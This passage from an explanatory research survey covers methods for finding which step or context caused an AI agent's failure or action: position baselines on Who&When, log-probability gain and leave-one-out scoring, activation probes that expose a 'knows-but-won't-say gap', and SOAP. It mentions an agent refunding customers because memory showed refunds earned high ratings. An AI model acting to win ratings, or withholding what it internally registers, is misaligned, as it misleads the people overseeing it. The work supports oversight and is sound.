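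They then scored rules that always name the first, middle or last step on 38 failures with a confirmed decisive step. The best rule was right 44.2% of the time, compared with 42.5% for random guessing, which scores this high because the runs are short. With so few runs, the 95% interval for the best rule is 29% to 60%, so position could still give a modest advantage, but not one close to 96%.

This kind of replay assumes that a perfect agent takes over, so it finds the step at which the damage became irreversible. Long before that step, the agent that was actually running might already have had little chance of recovering.

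Position matters less on Who&When, but guessing by position alone still beats the best original methods. Always naming the second step is right in about 26% of the algorithm-generated runs, slightly more often than the best original method. On the hand-crafted runs, always naming the last step scores 12%, against 9% for the best original method. The recent scores of 52.4% and 39.3% are well above both rules, so the newer models must be using information in the text.

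### How one component changes an action's probability

An investigator may also want to explain an action in a run that succeeded. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that immediately refunds a customer who asks about a delayed parcel. The agent offered the refund because its memory recorded that earlier refunds had earned high ratings.

Their method splits the history into components c_1, c_2 and so on, such as a user's message, a memory entry or a tool result. It reveals them to the model one at a time and measures how much each one raises the log-probability of the action a that the agent took:

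gain_i = log p(a | c_1, …, c_i) − log p(a | c_1, …, c_{i−1})

Suppose the probability of the refund is 1% after the customer's question, 50% after the memory entry and 60% after a tool result. The memory entry's gain is log(0.5/0.01), or about 3.9, and the tool result's is log(0.6/0.5), or about 0.2. The method would identify the memory entry as the main influence.

Leave-one-out scoring instead deletes one component from the full history, as Wei and colleagues did with chains of thought, and measures how far the action's log-probability falls. The two methods can give different results when the history repeats itself. If the memory entry and the tool result both recommend a refund, the gain goes mostly to whichever came first, but deleting either one may change little because the other remains.

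Qian and colleagues then rank the sentences within a component by combining the effect of deleting each sentence with how well it supports the action by itself. In about 94% of cases, the top-ranked sentence was one that all five human annotators had chosen, compared with 81% when ranking by deletion alone. But the test used only eight runs, which the researchers had constructed, and the annotators also judged influence by reading.

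None of these scores measures an effect on the final outcome, because the calculation stops at the action. The model doesn't carry out an alternative action, so the environment doesn't respond to one and nothing later in the run changes. A misleading message that makes a wrong database lookup ten times as likely could get a high score even if the agent noticed the mistake one step later and finished the task. Deleting a component also leaves the later history unchanged, including any notes the agent wrote because of that component, so the score is closer to a direct effect on one action.

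The scores also depend on which model calculates them. When investigators can reach the acting model only through another company's interface, they often have to calculate the scores with a different model. Liu and colleagues tried this with small open models on questions about where an agent's action came from. The gain method ranked the right source first 26% of the time with Qwen3.5-2B, but only 0.1% of the time with Granite 3.3-2B.

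Liu and colleagues also point out that one action can have several sources. If an agent cancels a flight, the airline's policy may explain why it was allowed to cancel, while the customer's first message may explain which reservation it chose. Their method therefore takes the investigator's question as an input. It contrasts the action with an alternative that lacks the feature being investigated, then uses derivatives to find which parts of the history favour the real action. With Granite, it ranked the right source first 57% of the time. They say these results describe evidence in the visible history and don't establish what happened inside the acting model.

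### Causes one step back and further back

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests how well the gain method and leave-one-out scoring find more distant causes. Its August 2026 benchmark covers ordinary task actions, unsafe actions and refusals. Language models helped write the labels, and the researchers did not check them by replay. The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled cause first, both for causes immediately before the behaviour and for those further back.

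| Behaviour | Gain: one step back | Gain: further back | Leave-one-out: one step back | Leave-one-out: further back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task action | 100% | 47% | 100% | 12% |
| Unsafe action | 41% | 30% | 85% | 37% |
| Refusal | 18% | 13% | 95% | 45% |
| All | 45% | 32% | 92% | 30% |

There are 511 causes one step back and 838 further back. In 117 of the 511, the agent had received only its system instructions and the user's request, so the answer was almost obvious. With task actions excluded, the gain method's score drops only slightly, from 29% at one step back to 24% further back, but leave-one-out scoring still falls from 90% to 40%.

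Leave-one-out scoring does very well when the cause is one step before the behaviour, but some of that success may reflect a preference for recent text, since deleting the latest message probably disturbs the wording of the next action whatever the real cause was. A rule that always named the component just before the behaviour would be right in all 511 of these cases and none of the others, for an overall score of 38%, compared with 37% for the gain method and 54% for leave-one-out scoring.

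### What a reader's internal activity reveals

Zheng and colleagues asked whether language models fail to find the decisive step or find it but don't name it. They gave Who&When transcripts to seven open models with up to 7 billion parameters. For each step, they recorded the model's internal activity at the last token, then trained a probe on labelled runs to pick out the decisive step.

The probes did much better than the models' answers. On the algorithm-generated runs, they found the right step 37% to 48% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 11% to 24% for the best prompt. On the hand-crafted runs, the probes found it 18% to 29% of the time, compared with 4% to 18% for prompts. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

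The comparison doesn't fully support that name. The probes learned from labelled examples, which the prompted models didn't have, so the probes could also have learned the annotators' habits, including where in a run they tend to place the error. Always choosing the second step scores 26% on the algorithm-generated runs. A classifier given only each step's position would show how much of the gap comes from such habits.

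The researchers also tried to get the models to state the answer. They found attention heads that tended to focus on the failing step in labelled runs, took a vote among them, and added the winning step to the activity of heads that help write the answer. This beat the best prompt for every model on both sets. For Qwen 7B, it raised accuracy on the algorithm-generated runs from 14% to 30%. This shows that a model's activity contains a useful signal that its answer leaves out. It's less clear whether that signal reflects knowledge of the cause, because heads that simply favoured early steps could also influence the vote.

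SOAP, the method from Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, looks for suspicious steps in failed runs without training on step labels. It feeds a set of failed runs to a language model and averages the model's activity over each step. It then finds the main directions in which these averages vary and selects a band of them. Most steps in a failed run are ordinary, so the method treats a step with little activity along the selected directions as suspicious.

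The most suspicious step is often not the original error. A wrong argument to a tool may look plausible, while the error messages and failed retries that follow look much worse. SOAP therefore passes some suspicion back to earlier steps:

new score of step i = score of step i + γ × average score of the later steps that draw on it

The average gives more weight to later steps whose text attends strongly to step i. For example, suppose a wrong tool call scores 3 and the error message that ends the run scores 5. If only the error message attends to the tool call and γ is 0.6, the tool call's new score is 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 6. The error message stays at 5, so the method now picks the tool call.

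With Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP found the right step in 47.6% of the algorithm-generated runs and 34.5% of the hand-crafted ones. Without passing suspicion back, it scored 39.2% and 33.3%. Replacing the attention step with a penalty that increased for later steps gave 40.7% on the algorithm-generated runs, so the attention pattern seems to do more than favor early steps.

SOAP still needs labels, though far fewer than a trained classifier. The researchers used a separate set of labelled runs to choose the band of directions, the layers and γ. The choice of band matters a great deal. On the algorithm-generated runs, the top directions alone scored 12.7% and the full set scored 12.2%.

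Both studies examine activity inside a model that reads the log afterwards. That activity may show which step looks wrong, but not what was happening inside the agent when it took the step.

### Finding steps worth testing

Reading a transcript takes far less compute than rerunning an agent. With one small model, Liu and colleagues' method took about three seconds per question on a single graphics processor. Reading transcripts also works for agents that no longer exist or that dealt with real customers, when there may be no other way to diagnose the failure.

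Methods that read transcripts are better at producing a shortlist than a single answer. On Liu and colleagues' questions, the right source was among the top five 87% of the time and ranked first 57% of the time. A shortlist is enough if someone can rerun the agent to test each candidate. In ReplayRCA, the best model chose repairs by reading the run, and they succeeded in just over half of the continuations.

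Testing every step of an average LongRCA run with five repaired continuations and five placebos per step would take about 1,560 continuations, while testing a shortlist of five steps would take 50.
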